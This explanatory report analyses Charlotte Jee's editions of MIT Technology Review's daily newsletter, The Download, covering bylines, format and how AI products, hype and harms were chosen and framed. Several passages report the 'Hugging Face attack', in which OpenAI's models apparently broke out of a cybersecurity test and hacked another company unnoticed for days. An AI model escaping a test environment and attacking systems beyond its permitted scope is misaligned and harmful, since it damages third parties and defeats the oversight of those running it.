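# Charlotte Jee and The Download: how MIT Technology Review's daily newsletter presented AI news

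## What is The Download, and which editions did Charlotte Jee write?

The Download is the weekday email newsletter of *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that dates back to 1899. The magazine also publishes each edition on its website. An edition opens with summaries of the magazine's own recent stories, then lists ten numbered stories, mostly from other outlets, and ends with something light. It covers AI alongside other subjects, such as heat pumps, measles and pig kidneys. The magazine has a separate weekly newsletter about AI, The Algorithm, which was at one time only for paying subscribers.

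Charlotte Jee wrote The Download for several years, seems to have stopped around the time she became an editor, and has since returned as a stand-in. This makes it tricky to tell which editions are hers. Rhiannon Williams wrote many of the editions from the years after ChatGPT came out, and Thomas Macaulay wrote several from 2026. All three use the same template, which includes a first-person sentence that stays the same no matter who is writing.

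### From reporter to news editor

According to *Charlotte Jee*, a staff biography on MIT Technology Review's events site, Jee became news editor "after several years as a news reporter alongside writing" the newsletter. The biography does not include any dates.

MIT Technology Review's staff list, *Our Team*, gives Jee's title as "Reporter, News" and names Niall Firth as news editor. The list is also undated, but it names Gideon Lichfield as editor in chief, and he left for *Wired* in early 2021, so it can't be much later than that. Jee was news editor by 12 December 2022, when that day's edition gave her that title and recommended one of the year's most-read stories, in which she had digital replicas made of her living parents to find out whether talking to such replicas might help with grief (MIT Technology Review, 2022). She was therefore promoted sometime within a period of roughly two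 years, and the available evidence doesn't narrow it further. The masthead of the January/February 2026 issue still lists Jee as news editor, with Firth as executive editor for the newsroom (MIT Technology Review, 2026).

The date she handed over the newsletter is equally unclear. The biography mentions the newsletter together with the reporting job, so she probably gave up both at about the same time, either before ChatGPT's release or just after it. Her successor was Rhiannon Williams, formerly of the *i* newspaper and the *Telegraph*. SXSW London's speaker page, *Rhiannon Williams*, describes her as a news reporter who "writes The Download", the same two jobs Jee once had.

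The best evidence for how the two women shared the work afterwards is Jee's greeting to readers on 12 February 2024. In *Join us at EmTech Digital Europe in London*, Jee (2024) wrote that she was "taking up the Download reins again until Rhiannon returns on March 4". So by then Williams was the regular writer and Jee was covering for her, this time for three weeks.

By the summer of 2026, Thomas Macaulay had the regular byline. His name is on an August edition that opens with MIT Technology Review's list of young innovators, and on the 22 October edition about the physical limits of computing, MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026). It is not clear when he took over from Williams.

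### The editions under Jee's name

The earliest known edition from Jee's time as a stand-in, *Inside the movement that's recapturing early internet whimsy with HTML* (Jee, 2023), came out just before Christmas 2023 and led with people who still build websites by hand. Two more date from the three weeks when Jee covered for Williams. In the later one, *China's next cultural export could be TikTok-style short soap operas* (Jee, 2024), Jee promised readers two-minute dramas for the phone, along with Wi-Fi sensing and the ways algorithms shape what people see and think. Jee's byline is also on editions from June 2024, February 2025 and December 2025.

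Jee's name is on at least five editions of *The Download* from the eight weekdays between Friday 24 July and about 4 August. The 24 July edition covered supercooled pig kidneys and Chinese chips (Jee, 2026). The next, on Monday 27 July, covered uranium enrichment and organ storage and has her name at the foot (MIT Technology Review, 2026). Her name also appears on the editions of 30 July, about 31 July and about 4 August. This looks very much like holiday cover for Macaulay, although no greeting survives to confirm it.

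| Date | Title (in italics, where known) and lead items |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2023 | *Inside the movement that's recapturing early internet whimsy with HTML*; the year in climate data |
| 12 February 2024 | *Join us at EmTech Digital Europe in London*; heat pump sales in the US |
| 27 February 2024 | *China's next cultural export could be TikTok-style short soap operas*; Wi-Fi sensing; algorithms |
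| 24 July 2026 | *The Download: an organ transplant breakthrough, and homegrown Chinese chips* |
| 27 July 2026 | Laser enrichment of uranium; keeping organs alive outside the body |
| 30 July 2026 | A security flaw in large language models; a rescued geothermal plant; South Korean chip workers |
| About 31 July 2026 | Montana's market for experimental drugs; a father who wants one of them for his son |
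| About 4 August 2026 | The US ban on imported robots |

The two approximate dates rest on the news stories that those editions link to, which pin them down to within a day or so.

The table has few editions from 2023. No edition with Jee's byline has turned up from March, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems, or from the week in November when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days. This is weak evidence that she wrote none, because the table is incomplete. Her three weeks of cover in February 2024 should have produced about fifteen editions, but the table includes only two of them.

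### The parts of an edition

The email of 12 February 2024 has all the parts, in what was then the usual order.

Jee begins with a greeting and a rundown of the day's contents. The lead items follow, summarizing the magazine's own stories. Here, the first promotes a conference on AI and offers newsletter readers a 30% discount on tickets. The second is a short piece by Casey Crownhart, who covers climate, about a chart of heat pump sales. Many lead items are excerpts from the magazine's weekly newsletters: The Algorithm (Mondays), The Spark (climate, Wednesdays) and The Checkup (biotech, Thursdays). Emails may also have a sponsor. The one from December 2023 went out "in partnership with" Infosys Cobalt, a cloud computing brand, and had a labelled advertisement for a cloud report between the lead items and the news.

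The middle of the edition is a numbered list of ten must-reads. Each has a headline, a comment of about a sentence and the name of the outlet in brackets, with a dollar sign if the outlet charges for access. The ninth item on 12 February, for example, was about a spreadsheet error that had cost a Norwegian wealth fund $92 million, and Jee's comment was "For real. Ouch."

Further links often follow under a plus sign, and some are in-house links to older *MIT Technology Review* stories on the same subject. For instance, a link to the magazine's piece on lab-grown meat and the climate follows a *New York Times* story about cultivated meat failing to make money. That day's ten must-reads came from ten different outlets, and five of them had in-house links, six in total. The list therefore points readers to the magazine's archive as well as to the wider press.

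The must-reads are followed by a quote of the day, which on 12 February came from Beeban Kidron, a British lawmaker who campaigns for children's rights online. Next, "The big story" features an older article from the magazine, in this case about making food for astronauts out of their own breath. "We can still have nice things" then offers a few links meant purely to cheer people up, including one to a bat eating a banana. Jee ends by asking readers to send her diamonds, "lab-made or otherwise", and signs with her first name.

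The template had changed only a little by 2026. "The big story" had become "One More Thing", and the invitation to send in cheerful links no longer mentioned tweeting. The web version opens with a standard sentence about "today's edition" and omits the email's greeting and sign-off, where the newsletter's writer talks to readers most directly.

### Whose words are whose

The byline at the top of an edition doesn't cover the whole text. The edition of about 4 August 2026 carries Jee's byline, but the AI reporter James O'Donnell signed the lead item, in which he remarks that humanoid robots are worse at using their hands than "my toddler".

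Lead items are therefore the work of the people who sign them. The edition of about 31 July 2026, for example, explains Montana's new scheme for selling experimental drugs and mentions that the testing so far may have been done "sometimes in as few as 10 healthy people". Some weeks later, the same phrase appeared in a nearly identical sentence in MIT Technology Review's August edition, this time under Macaulay's byline. Jessica Hamzelou reported the story and signed both items, so neither Jee nor Macaulay should get credit or blame for the wording.

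The comment line in the 30 July edition attributes the American ban on foreign robots to the FCC, the communications regulator, but O'Donnell's lead item a few days later attributes it to the Federal Trade Commission. The FCC is probably correct, since the 27 July edition had already carried a story about an FCC ban on foreign-made drones. If so, the mistake is O'Donnell's, and Jee can be blamed at most for not catching it.

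Unsigned lead items take more care to attribute. The February 2024 conference promotion is unsigned, but the "I" in it is plainly Jee, who lists the two people she will interview on stage. Other unsigned items are in-house promotions that anyone on the staff could have written, such as the notice in Macaulay's edition of 22 October 2026 for a recorded conversation about AI-designed viruses.

Jee's job as a news editor is to make sure the magazine has news stories, so she may well have commissioned or edited some of the newsletter's lead items, including on days when somebody else wrote it. The editions don't show which ones, or who picks the lead items on a given day. It is fair to assume that Jee had some influence over them, but not to quote them as her opinions.

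The older features have their own authors as well. The quote of the day is in the speaker's words, and choosing it doesn't imply agreement. On 24 July 2026, Jee quoted the voiceover of a Meta advertisement and added her own, perhaps slightly dry, note that the advertisement "exhorts us to be more optimistic about AI".

The comment lines in the must-reads are the closest an edition comes to the voice of the person on the byline. They vary in how much they reveal about the writer's views. When the European Union fined Google almost $1 billion, Jee's comment was "For competition breaches over apps and search", which only gives the reason for the fine. In the same edition, she gave her own reaction to a story on how newly rich technology workers would handle their money, writing "What a nice problem to have to grapple with!"

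Some cases fall in between. In December 2023, Jee linked to a *Scientific American* article under the headline "Science fiction is kinda ruining the world", and wrote that billionaires who grew up on dystopian novels are now determined to make them real. She may have been summarizing the article's argument, agreeing with it, or, most likely, doing some of both. Such a comment is decent evidence of what she thought was worth sharing, but weaker evidence of what she believed.

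The headlines in the list also seem to be largely the newsletter writer's work. They can be compared with the originals because a news story's web address usually keeps a few words of its original headline. One must-read of about 4 August 2026 links to a story in *STAT*, a medical news site, whose address is about a mystery patient and doctors who want the same access for their own patients. The headline under Jee's byline was about Eli Lilly letting people apply to try an unapproved obesity drug. Macaulay made a bigger change on 22 October. The top story in that list was from Reuters, and its address is about an EU agency warning that websites may have to go offline, but the newsletter's headline was that AI had "uncovered a decade-old flaw threatening much of the web". Both may well be accurate, but Macaulay, rather than Reuters, seems to have decided to put AI first.

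The newsletter's stock phrases don't show who wrote an edition. Every list of must-reads begins with the writer claiming to have "combed the internet" for the day's most fun, important, scary or fascinating stories. That sentence is in Jee's editions of 2023, 2024 and 2026 and in both of Macaulay's. It is also in the edition of 12 December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The first must-read in that edition is "ChatGPT doesn't always tell the truth", with a comment beneath that the chatbot "states things so confidently that it's easy to be fooled". Jee almost certainly didn't write that comment. Her name appears in the edition because MIT Technology Review was recommending her story about talking to the dead, and the recommendation refers to her in the third person.

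## How did Jee's editions choose AI stories?

The must-reads are also the best record of which AI stories Jee thought were worth reading. In three of her editions from late July 2026, 12 of the 30 must-reads were clearly about AI and another five arguably were. The 12 were often about AI companies in difficulty or AI's effect on other people's work, and none was about the launch of a new AI model or product.

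The three are MIT Technology Review's editions of 24 July, 27 July and about 28 July. The last led with an essay on the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test earlier that month and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The count leaves out Jee's editions from 2023 to 2025, so it can't show whether she ran more AI stories over time.

### The rule and the count

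A must-read counts as an AI story if its headline or comment line is about AI systems, companies as makers of AI, or the chips, data centers and rules for AI. Nothing else in the edition counts, including the further links under each story.

| Edition | Clearly AI | Borderline | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 4 (data centers in space, an AI "kill switch", a shortage of computer science professors, AI errors in a court transcript) | 1 (Chinese chips) | 5 |
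| 27 July | 3 (how to respond to Chinese AI, OpenAI's hacking agent, AI and jobs) | 1 (modern Luddites) | 6 |
| About 28 July | 5 (AI stocks, exposed Claude chats, AI music on Spotify, faces for rent, Microsoft's bad year) | 3 (smart glasses, bots, robotaxis) | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 13 |

Of the stories not counted as AI, the chips story came closest. It was about China's push to replace American chips, which in practice largely means AI chips, and two of the three links under it were about Chinese AI. But neither the headline nor the comment mentions AI. Similarly, the Luddite story was about an anti-technology movement in general, with a link under it to a piece on "AI malaise". Meta's smart glasses have AI features, but the complaint was about privacy. Robotaxis run on machine learning, but this item was about cars arriving in London for testing. The bots that now outnumber humans in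 web traffic include many simple scripts.

Counting only stories that name AI or an AI company would exclude the one about data centers in space and give a total of 11. Including all the borderline cases would give 17, more than half. The rule probably also misses some stories about money from AI. It excludes the 24 July story about newly rich technology workers, but a few days later Jee's quote of the day was about charities hoping for a windfall from the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. The quote of the day was about AI in all three editions.

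AI stories also tended to come early, with eight of the 12 in the top half of their lists. An AI story came first on 27 July and around 28 July, and a story about Chinese chips came first on 24 July. Stories about dating apps, a raccoon called Jimothy and a spooky corner of video games came last. Jee's lists run roughly from serious to silly, and she mostly put AI among the serious stories.

However, only the edition from about 28 July led with AI. The other two led with pig kidneys and uranium, so someone who read only the top of each email would have thought The Download was a science newsletter.

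### One list from top to bottom

The list from about 28 July has the most AI news of the three. It opened with a *Financial Times* story about a worldwide sell-off in AI stocks, and Jee put three links under it for context. The first was to a report in *The Information* that a Chinese company had started making a key piece of chip equipment, which had helped to set off the selling. The second was to a *New York Times* story about Chinese AI firms struggling to turn a profit, and the third was to an in-house explainer, "What even is the AI bubble?".

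The second item was a BBC story about people's chats with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that anyone online could read. The comment line was a reminder that OpenAI had had almost the same problem with ChatGPT a year earlier. The next items were about a "fire cloud" over France, the country's first, and then Meta's glasses.

The next three stories were also about AI. *404 Media*, a small site owned by its journalists, reported on efforts to measure how much AI-generated music is on Spotify. *Rest of World*, which covers technology outside the West, had a story about people in China who rent out their faces to AI. *Business Insider* reported that rivals with better AI tools were threatening Microsoft in several areas. The stories about bots, robotaxis and video games completed the list.

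The people renting out their faces often do so for microdramas, the short soap operas that Jee's newsletter had presented as a cultural export in February 2024. By 2026 the industry relied increasingly on AI, and Jee could link to a piece in her own magazine about how the dramas "became AI content machines". An editor whose interests hadn't changed would therefore still have run more AI stories, because AI had moved into subjects she already covered. The court stenographer on 24 July and the music on Spotify are similar cases. Any rise in the AI share of the list over the years would be partly due to AI's spread into such subjects.

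### In-house links

Ten of the 30 must-reads had an in-house link, including seven of the 12 clear AI stories and two of the 13 stories that had nothing to do with AI. The tenth was the link to "AI malaise" in the item on the Luddites. Eight of the ten links led to articles about AI or its data centers, and the other two to biotech articles on peptides and gene editing.

The simplest explanation is that the magazine has published a great deal about AI and presumably little about subjects such as raccoons. The menu on MIT Technology Review's website has three subject headings: AI, biotech and climate, in that order. But supply doesn't explain everything. Two of the three lists had a story about European wildfires and one had a story about electric vehicles, and none of these had an in-house link, even though the magazine regularly covers climate. Perhaps nothing in the archive fitted, or Jee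 may have been in a hurry.

The links are weaker evidence of Jee's own judgment than the must-reads are. On 27 July, she linked to the magazine's piece about Chinese models setting "Trump's AI world at war with itself" under a story about Silicon Valley's split over Chinese AI. Macaulay had linked to the same piece a few days earlier, under a story about talks between the US and China, in the newsletter's first edition on the Hugging Face attack. The piece was recent and covered a continuing story, so either writer would have had reason to promote it.

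Still, the links affect what a reader takes away, because they often pair another outlet's news with *MIT Technology Review*'s interpretation of the subject. For example, someone who clicked through from the *Wall Street Journal*'s story on AI and jobs would land on the magazine's "reality check" on the same subject.

### What kind of AI story, and from where

The 12 AI stories came from ten outlets. Only the BBC and *404 Media* supplied two each, and the rest came from large newspapers, a news agency, a magazine and websites. Across all 30 must-reads, the BBC appeared four times, and *404 Media* appeared once in every edition. Jee clearly liked *404 Media*. She used it for the stories about the stenographer, the Luddites and the AI music, which were odd or funny and which a bigger newsroom might have passed over.

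| Kind of story | Number | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Product launch | 0 | |
| Company in trouble | 3 | OpenAI not noticing its agent's hacking; the exposed Claude chats; Microsoft |
| Harm or side effect | 3 | Pollution from data centers in space; AI companies hiring away professors; AI music on Spotify |
| Money and jobs | 2 | The sell-off; the job losses that haven't arrived |
| Government | 2 | The "kill switch"; the response to Chinese AI |
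| Use by the public | 2 | The stenographer; faces for rent |

The sorting is rough, since some stories fit more than one category. The exposed chats harmed the people who wrote them and also embarrassed Anthropic, and the story about professors could go under money. The zero in the first row is more reliable, because the closest thing to a launch in any of the three lists is the robotaxi story, which is borderline as AI news and was only about testing.

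Jee linked to outside reporting for all 12 stories, never to a company's own announcement. A news story can still originate in a company statement. For example, US lawmakers were pushing for a "kill switch" because of an attack that OpenAI itself had disclosed. But in the 27 July list, Jee followed up that disclosure with a Reuters story in which unnamed sources said OpenAI had failed to notice the hacking for days, something the company had much less reason to publicize.

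### Compared with the British press in 2018

Jee's choices can be compared with an earlier study of how the British press covered AI, published in 2018 by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford. According to New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, more than half of the articles in the study focused on new industry products, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. The study also found that journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to a problem.

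Jee's lists look very different. None of her 12 AI stories was about a new product, and Musk isn't in any of the 30 headlines or comment lines, though he appears in one of the older features, about repairing Starlink equipment in Ukraine. His absence means little, since at a rate of 12% one would expect only one or two mentions in 12 stories. The lack of product stories is harder to attribute to chance. If more than half of the stories available to Jee had been about products, 12 stories picked at random would have had less than a one in 4,000 chance of including none.

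This doesn't make Jee more critical than the British press. The study looked at whole newspaper articles, whereas Jee picked ten stories a day from other outlets. The study also predates ChatGPT by four years. In 2018 companies still had to introduce AI to the public. By 2026 AI was big enough to move stock markets and cause diplomatic rows, so newspapers had many more kinds of AI story to write.

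At least seven of the 12 stories were still about technology companies or their investors: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Spotify, the AI stocks, the firms hiring professors and the Silicon Valley split. The companies were in the news because something had gone wrong or because they disagreed with each other.

### How much the news decides

All three editions come from the same few days and include stories connected to the attack that OpenAI disclosed. Macaulay had already put the disclosure at the top of his list. Jee then ran the "kill switch" story on 24 July, the Reuters follow-up on 27 July and, about a day later, an essay by Will Douglas Heaven, the magazine's senior AI editor, as the lead item. Leaving any of these out would have been strange. Without the attack, the stories would have been different, and perhaps fewer would have been about AI.

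The lack of launches may also be an accident of timing. Another edition from around that summer had a subtitle saying that OpenAI had "unveiled its long-awaited 'super app'", so The Download did cover big launches when there were any. Jee would probably have run that one too. The Spotify coverage also depended on the day. In late July, Jee commented that people were desperate for the company to start labelling AI-generated music. The August edition under Macaulay's byline reported that Spotify had agreed to label AI artists, because Macaulay happened to be on duty when the company made its announcement.

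Macaulay's two lists are a useful but small check on Jee's. Each has at least five clear AI stories, while Jee's have three to five. Macaulay's also have a little more company news, including Anthropic adding watermarks to Claude's output in August, alongside the Spotify decision. The difference is too small to attribute to either writer's taste.

The newsletter's lead subject could change from one day to the next. On three consecutive days in February 2025, the titles in MIT Technology Review's feed covered selling with AI, then Microsoft's quantum chip, then cuts to American science.

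The figure of 12 out of 30 is therefore imprecise. Even if the 30 stories were a random sample of everything Jee ever picked, the true share of AI stories could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. They aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. There is also no record of the stories Jee read and turned down, which would be better evidence of her preferences than the ones she ran.

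## How did they treat AI products, companies and hype?

Jee was most critical of AI products that people had already bought, and kindest to one that wasn't yet on sale. The reporting mostly supports her digs at Microsoft's Copilot and Meta's glasses, though she tended to leave out details that favored the companies. She was usually neutral about markets and corporate strategy. This pattern is based on a handful of very short remarks, so it may be partly due to chance.

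### Products people had, and one they didn't

In December 2025, Jee linked to a Quartz story about how much people dislike Copilot, Microsoft's name for dozens of AI assistants in Word, Outlook, Teams and other software. She wrote, "It's like Clippy all over again", referring to the animated paperclip that used to pester people in Word.

Quartz backed up the joke with examples. One writer couldn't get rid of the Copilot icon, and Microsoft's support staff could only suggest installing an older version of Office. A corporate trainer spent more than 100 hours with Copilot and found that it added to her work. She drafted emails with it because her manager wanted her to, then cut the bullet points and platitudes. Her manager then ran the emails through Copilot again, which put the bullet points and platitudes back.

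The Quartz story also compares Copilot to Clippy, but it adds a kinder point. People only mock a product on that scale if everyone knows it, so the complaints may show how widely Copilot had spread. Jee left this point out, which is understandable in a six-word comment.

Quartz relied mainly on anecdotes, but later figures point the same way. According to Futurism's *Abandon Ship* (2026), the research firm Recon Analytics surveyed more than 150,000 US customers and found that the share of paying Copilot subscribers who preferred it as their main chatbot fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026. Analysts at Citi found that some companies were using only about 10% of the subscriptions they had paid for. By contrast, *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes and Spielman, 2025), Microsoft's own research from the month of Jee's joke, analyzed a sample of 37.5 million Copilot conversations and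 reported that people often turned to Copilot for important matters such as their health. This shows that people used Copilot a lot, but not how many of them liked it.

Humane's AI Pin was a much clearer failure. The screenless device, worn on clothing, answered spoken questions and was supposed to replace the smartphone. Jee's edition of 19 February 2025 covered its end. Nolan reported in *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million* (2025) that HP took most of Humane's staff and its software but not the pin business. Existing pins would stop working normally within days, and only customers still in the 90-day return period could get a refund.

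Jee put Humane's former value at "nearly $1 billion", a generous rounding of the $850 million reported in Gizmodo's *Humane Bricks Its AI Pin as It Gets Acquired by HP*. The fall was steep by either figure, since HP paid about half of the $230 million Humane had raised from investors.

Jee's warmest comment was about Google's smart glasses, in the same edition as the Clippy joke. She mentioned their "rave reviews" and added "Watch out, Apple and Meta". The reviews were good. In TechRadar's *I tried the next-gen Android XR prototype smart glasses*, probably the story she linked to, Lance Ulanoff described the glasses translating a Chinese speaker live with "astonishing" speed and apparent accuracy. The full headline of Tom's Guide's *I just tried Google's Android XR glasses* includes the claim that Meta and Apple "are in trouble", which is almost Jee's line. Android Authority's reviewer found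 the glasses far more advanced than the version Google had shown earlier that year.

However, all three reviewers were trying prototypes. Google ran Ulanoff's demonstration, and he noted that the company had said little about battery life and that the models with displays were still months from sale, if not longer. In July 2026, *Android XR prototype glasses hands-on*, a post on the blog Skarredghost (2026), still described a prototype, with a launch expected "soon". Jee's warning to Apple and Meta was therefore early at best. The AI Pin was a reason for caution, because its first demonstration had also excited people, and the terrible reviews came only once it shipped.

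This is also the comment that comes closest to spreading hype. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied company websites, statements by prominent technology figures and *New York Times* articles to see how chatbots became so hyped. Bareis argues that companies can't create hype alone, because they need an audience, including journalists, to pass the excitement on. One of the study's four ingredients of hype is a "battle" between technology giants, staged as a spectacle. "Watch out, Apple and Meta" is a very small example of that.

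Jee made her harshest comment on a product in late July 2026, when she wrote in a headline that Meta was "screwing up its smart glasses rollout". She called the company's response to privacy problems "invariably too little, and too late". A link underneath included the glasses' nickname, "pervert glasses".

There was good reason to be critical. Fortune (2026) described a lawsuit alleging that contractors in Kenya were reviewing footage that users had shared, including videos of people undressing or in the bathroom. Meta said in its defense that it had designed the camera with privacy in mind and that a white light flashes whenever someone takes a photo or video. That same month, Meta updated the glasses to crack down on covert recording while reportedly testing a "super-sensing" prototype (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*).

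"Too late" seems fair for the update, since people had been complaining for months. "Invariably" goes too far, because the warning light wasn't an afterthought. Jee may have taken the judgment from the *Verge* article she linked to, but she put it in her own comment line without a hedge.

### Companies and markets

Jee shared less of her own opinion when she wrote about money. On the AI stock sell-off of July 2026, she wrote that "Chip and memory stocks are bearing the brunt so far", which is a plain summary except perhaps for "so far". MIT Technology Review did, however, mention the sell-off in the edition's title, *OpenAI's predictable hack, and an AI stock sell-off*.

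Jee's list partly blamed the selling on a report about Chinese chip equipment. West Virginia University's *From the AI Frontier* (2026), a monthly digest, instead connects a Nasdaq sell-off that summer to cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights. Both could be right, and explanations of market moves are often guesswork, but neither implies that AI doesn't work. If investors were selling because good AI was getting cheaper, that would be bad for some American companies and good for their customers. By linking to an explainer on the "AI bubble", Jee nudged readers toward a gloomier reading than the news required.

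Jee's headline for the story about Microsoft's AI rivals, "Microsoft is having a torrid year", is about half right. In a January Bloomberg column, *Microsoft Has Lost Its AI Sparkle*, Dave Lee (2026) argued that the company's early lead was over. Its shares had fallen about 11% from their October peak, and they fell by as much as another 8.1% after its results came out. Yet those results showed profit up by almost a quarter, excluding the effect of its investment in OpenAI. Microsoft was in trouble as an AI company, but at the start of the year, at least, the business as a whole was doing very well.

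An AI lab can also recover quickly from a bad year. The analyst Benedict Evans (2026) wrote in July that the leading labs overtake each other every month or two and that none has a lasting lead.

Jee's choice of two company stories in February 2025 is more interesting than her comments on them. One, The Information's *Google's AI Efforts Marred by Turf Disputes*, reported that the staff behind NotebookLM, a tool that summarizes documents and can turn them into podcasts, had clashed with the Workspace division, which runs Gmail and Docs. Workspace employees argued that the tool would conflict with their own plans, and one source claimed that they tried to shut it down. NotebookLM then became a rare AI hit for Google, so Jee was showing readers the internal conflict behind a successful product.

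The sources were anonymous, but other reporting makes internal competition at Google plausible. In The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), former DeepMind researcher Anna Goldie said the company had offered her more computing power to persuade her to stay.

The other story was that Mira Murati, a former senior OpenAI executive, had launched Thinking Machines Lab. Jee linked to Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025), which described a company of about 30 people that wanted AI to work with humans rather than just replace them. Murati gave no details of a product or funding, so there was very little to judge.

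The company later raised a record $2 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released anything. It didn't release its first model, Inkling, until July 2026, and it said that Inkling wasn't the strongest model available, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). By then, either strong praise or mockery would have looked a little foolish.

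Jee sometimes criticized AI companies as a group. She blamed them for the shortage of computer science professors, writing that they "keep snapping them up, to our general detriment". But a few days later, Google DeepMind broke up the team behind AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting protein shapes, and she simply explained that the industry was moving from specialist tools toward general AI agents for science. In doing so, she took for granted that general agents can do useful scientific work.

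### Two lead items about big claims

The edition of 19 February 2025 also included Peter Andrey Smith's proposal to counter hype by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on new technologies from the early 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The item praised the office as a "debunking arm". Smith worried that politicians and employers might otherwise take claims about AI at face value and let machines replace human judgment.

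The office did debunk things. Its 1983 review of lie detectors, for example, found only limited evidence that they worked. But the label is too narrow, because most of the office's reports set out policy options without recommending one. Critics usually complained that the reports took too long for lawmakers to use, and that would be a bigger problem with AI, where the best model changes every month or two. Congress also has a partial substitute, since its Government Accountability Office now writes technology assessments. Smith's proposal is still reasonable, but a new office would have to work much faster than the old one.

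According to a listing of MIT Technology Review's edition, the item above it argued that because AI increasingly shapes what people buy, companies should care about how AI models perceive their brands. Jee's readers got this advice on selling to people through chatbots right before the warning about magical thinking. The two are compatible, because a technology can be both overhyped and important.

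The lead item from December 2025 introduced a conversation between Will Douglas Heaven and Tim Bradshaw of the *Financial Times* about how AI will have changed the world by 2030. Views range from those of forecasters who expect AI's impact over the next decade to exceed that of the Industrial Revolution to the view that AI is "normal technology", which is associated with the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

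The second group can accept that AI is improving fast. They argue that after something is invented, companies still have to build products around it, and workers and institutions have to change their habits, which took decades with electricity. The main counterargument is that AI, unlike electricity, might do much of that work itself, including the research that leads to better AI. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how quickly new abilities lead to wider change. Jee's item presented both views.

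### The newsletter's line under other writers

The Download was skeptical of AI products well before these editions. In mid-February 2023, about a week after Microsoft and Google showed off their chatbot search engines, it led with "Why you shouldn't trust AI search engines", by Melissa Heikkilä, who wrote The Algorithm at the time. Microsoft's new Bing had given people wrong answers. Google's advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error that wiped $100 billion off the company's market value. Heikkilä concluded that language models were "simply not ready to be used like this at this scale".

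In October 2023, Heikkilä made a similar argument about AI assistants, after OpenAI, Meta and Google had enabled their chatbots to search the web and help with personal tasks. She thought this was risky because the models still made things up and were easy to hack.

The magazine later turned this attitude into regular features. The AI Hype Index, which began in 2024, sorts recent AI news by how much is real and how much is hype. The editors place each item by their own judgment, so the index reflects the magazine's opinion.

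The "hype correction" package of December 2025 was more substantial. The magazine's own account of the project, on the Online Journalism Awards page *Hype Correction*, lists an opening essay by Heaven, a piece by James O'Donnell on how Sam Altman's words had shaped expectations, and a feature by Edd Gent on whether AI tools make programmers more productive. Michelle Kim asked whether AI would replace lawyers and answered "not yet, and maybe not ever". The package also included an explainer on the AI bubble by Alex Heath, almost certainly the one Jee linked to seven months later under an item on the stock sell-off.

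Jee was writing in an established house style when she made fun of Copilot, so it's hard to tell how much of the skepticism was her own.

### Was the skepticism right?

The Download was a pretty good guide to products. The AI Pin failed, and many people who paid for Copilot preferred something else. AI products still had problems in summer 2026, when Evans called OpenAI's new ChatGPT Work app "incredibly chaotic, confused and messy" and noted that the company had discontinued its AI web browser, Atlas. People were also still trusting AI too much. The West Virginia digest cites a study in which AI advice cut people's accuracy from 27% to 9% while raising their confidence from 30% to 76%. This is only one study, and people got most of the questions wrong even without help, but Heikkilä had warned about this kind of harm.

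The skepticism did much worse as a guide to what AI would be able to do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists some milestones: a bar exam pass in March 2023, a silver medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, gold a year later, and then Anthropic's Claude Mythos finding previously unknown flaws in software. Clark has an obvious interest in making AI look impressive, but the trend is real. By late 2026, AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

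Heikkilä was right that the search engines of February 2023 weren't ready. But part of her explanation was that language models have "no knowledge of what the sentences they spew actually mean". Whatever its merits as philosophy, that claim was a poor guide to the next three years, because models built on the same basic approach became far more capable. Kim's "not yet" on lawyers was a sensible judgment about 2025, but "maybe not ever" is much riskier when the technology is moving this fast.

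In late July 2026, Platformer, another technology newsletter, argued against "AI denialism", noting that the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face attack had found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Jee acknowledged the attack as well as AI's limited effect on jobs. In MIT Technology Review's edition of 27 July, the fourth must-read was about the attack, and the fifth was about the AI jobs wipeout that "still hasn't arrived". The text of a link under the fifth went further, saying that AI's impact was "increasingly falling short of expectations". A model can be good enough to break into another company's computers while most offices are still working out how to use Copilot, and a reader who saw only the jokes about Copilot would have missed how capable the models were.

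## How did they treat AI harms and safety claims?

Most of the harm stories in Jee's editions reflect worse on the people using or selling AI than on the technology. The main exception came in July 2026, when Jee wrote that OpenAI's models "went rogue". A few days later, her newsletter led with Will Douglas Heaven's argument that they hadn't. Heaven was right that OpenAI should have seen the problem coming, but that doesn't settle whether the models misbehaved.

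### Face recognition and a deepfake

MIT Technology Review was covering AI harms long before ChatGPT. In July 2019, it ran a news brief on the London police's trials of face recognition, which compared passers-by with a watchlist. The archived copy has no byline, so it's unclear whether Jee wrote it.

The brief gave two error rates that look impossible to reconcile. University of Essex researchers had found that the system was wrong 81% of the time, because only eight of its 42 matches were correct. The police insisted that it made a mistake in only one in 1,000 cases, but hadn't explained how they calculated this.

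Both figures can be true, because they probably measure different things. Fussey and Murray (2019) accounted for the 42 matches in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Officers rejected 16 after looking at the images. They tried to stop people over the other 26, lost four of them in the crowd and checked the identities of the remaining 22. Fourteen were the wrong person and eight were the right one. Those eight are 19% of the 42 matches, and the other 34 make up the 81%.

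The police most likely divided the number of mistakes by the number of faces the cameras had scanned, nearly all of which belonged to people who weren't on any list. If the cameras had scanned 34,000 faces, for example, 34 false alarms would be an error rate of one in 1,000. Someone walking past would then have had a very small chance of setting off a false alarm, but about four in five alarms would still have been wrong.

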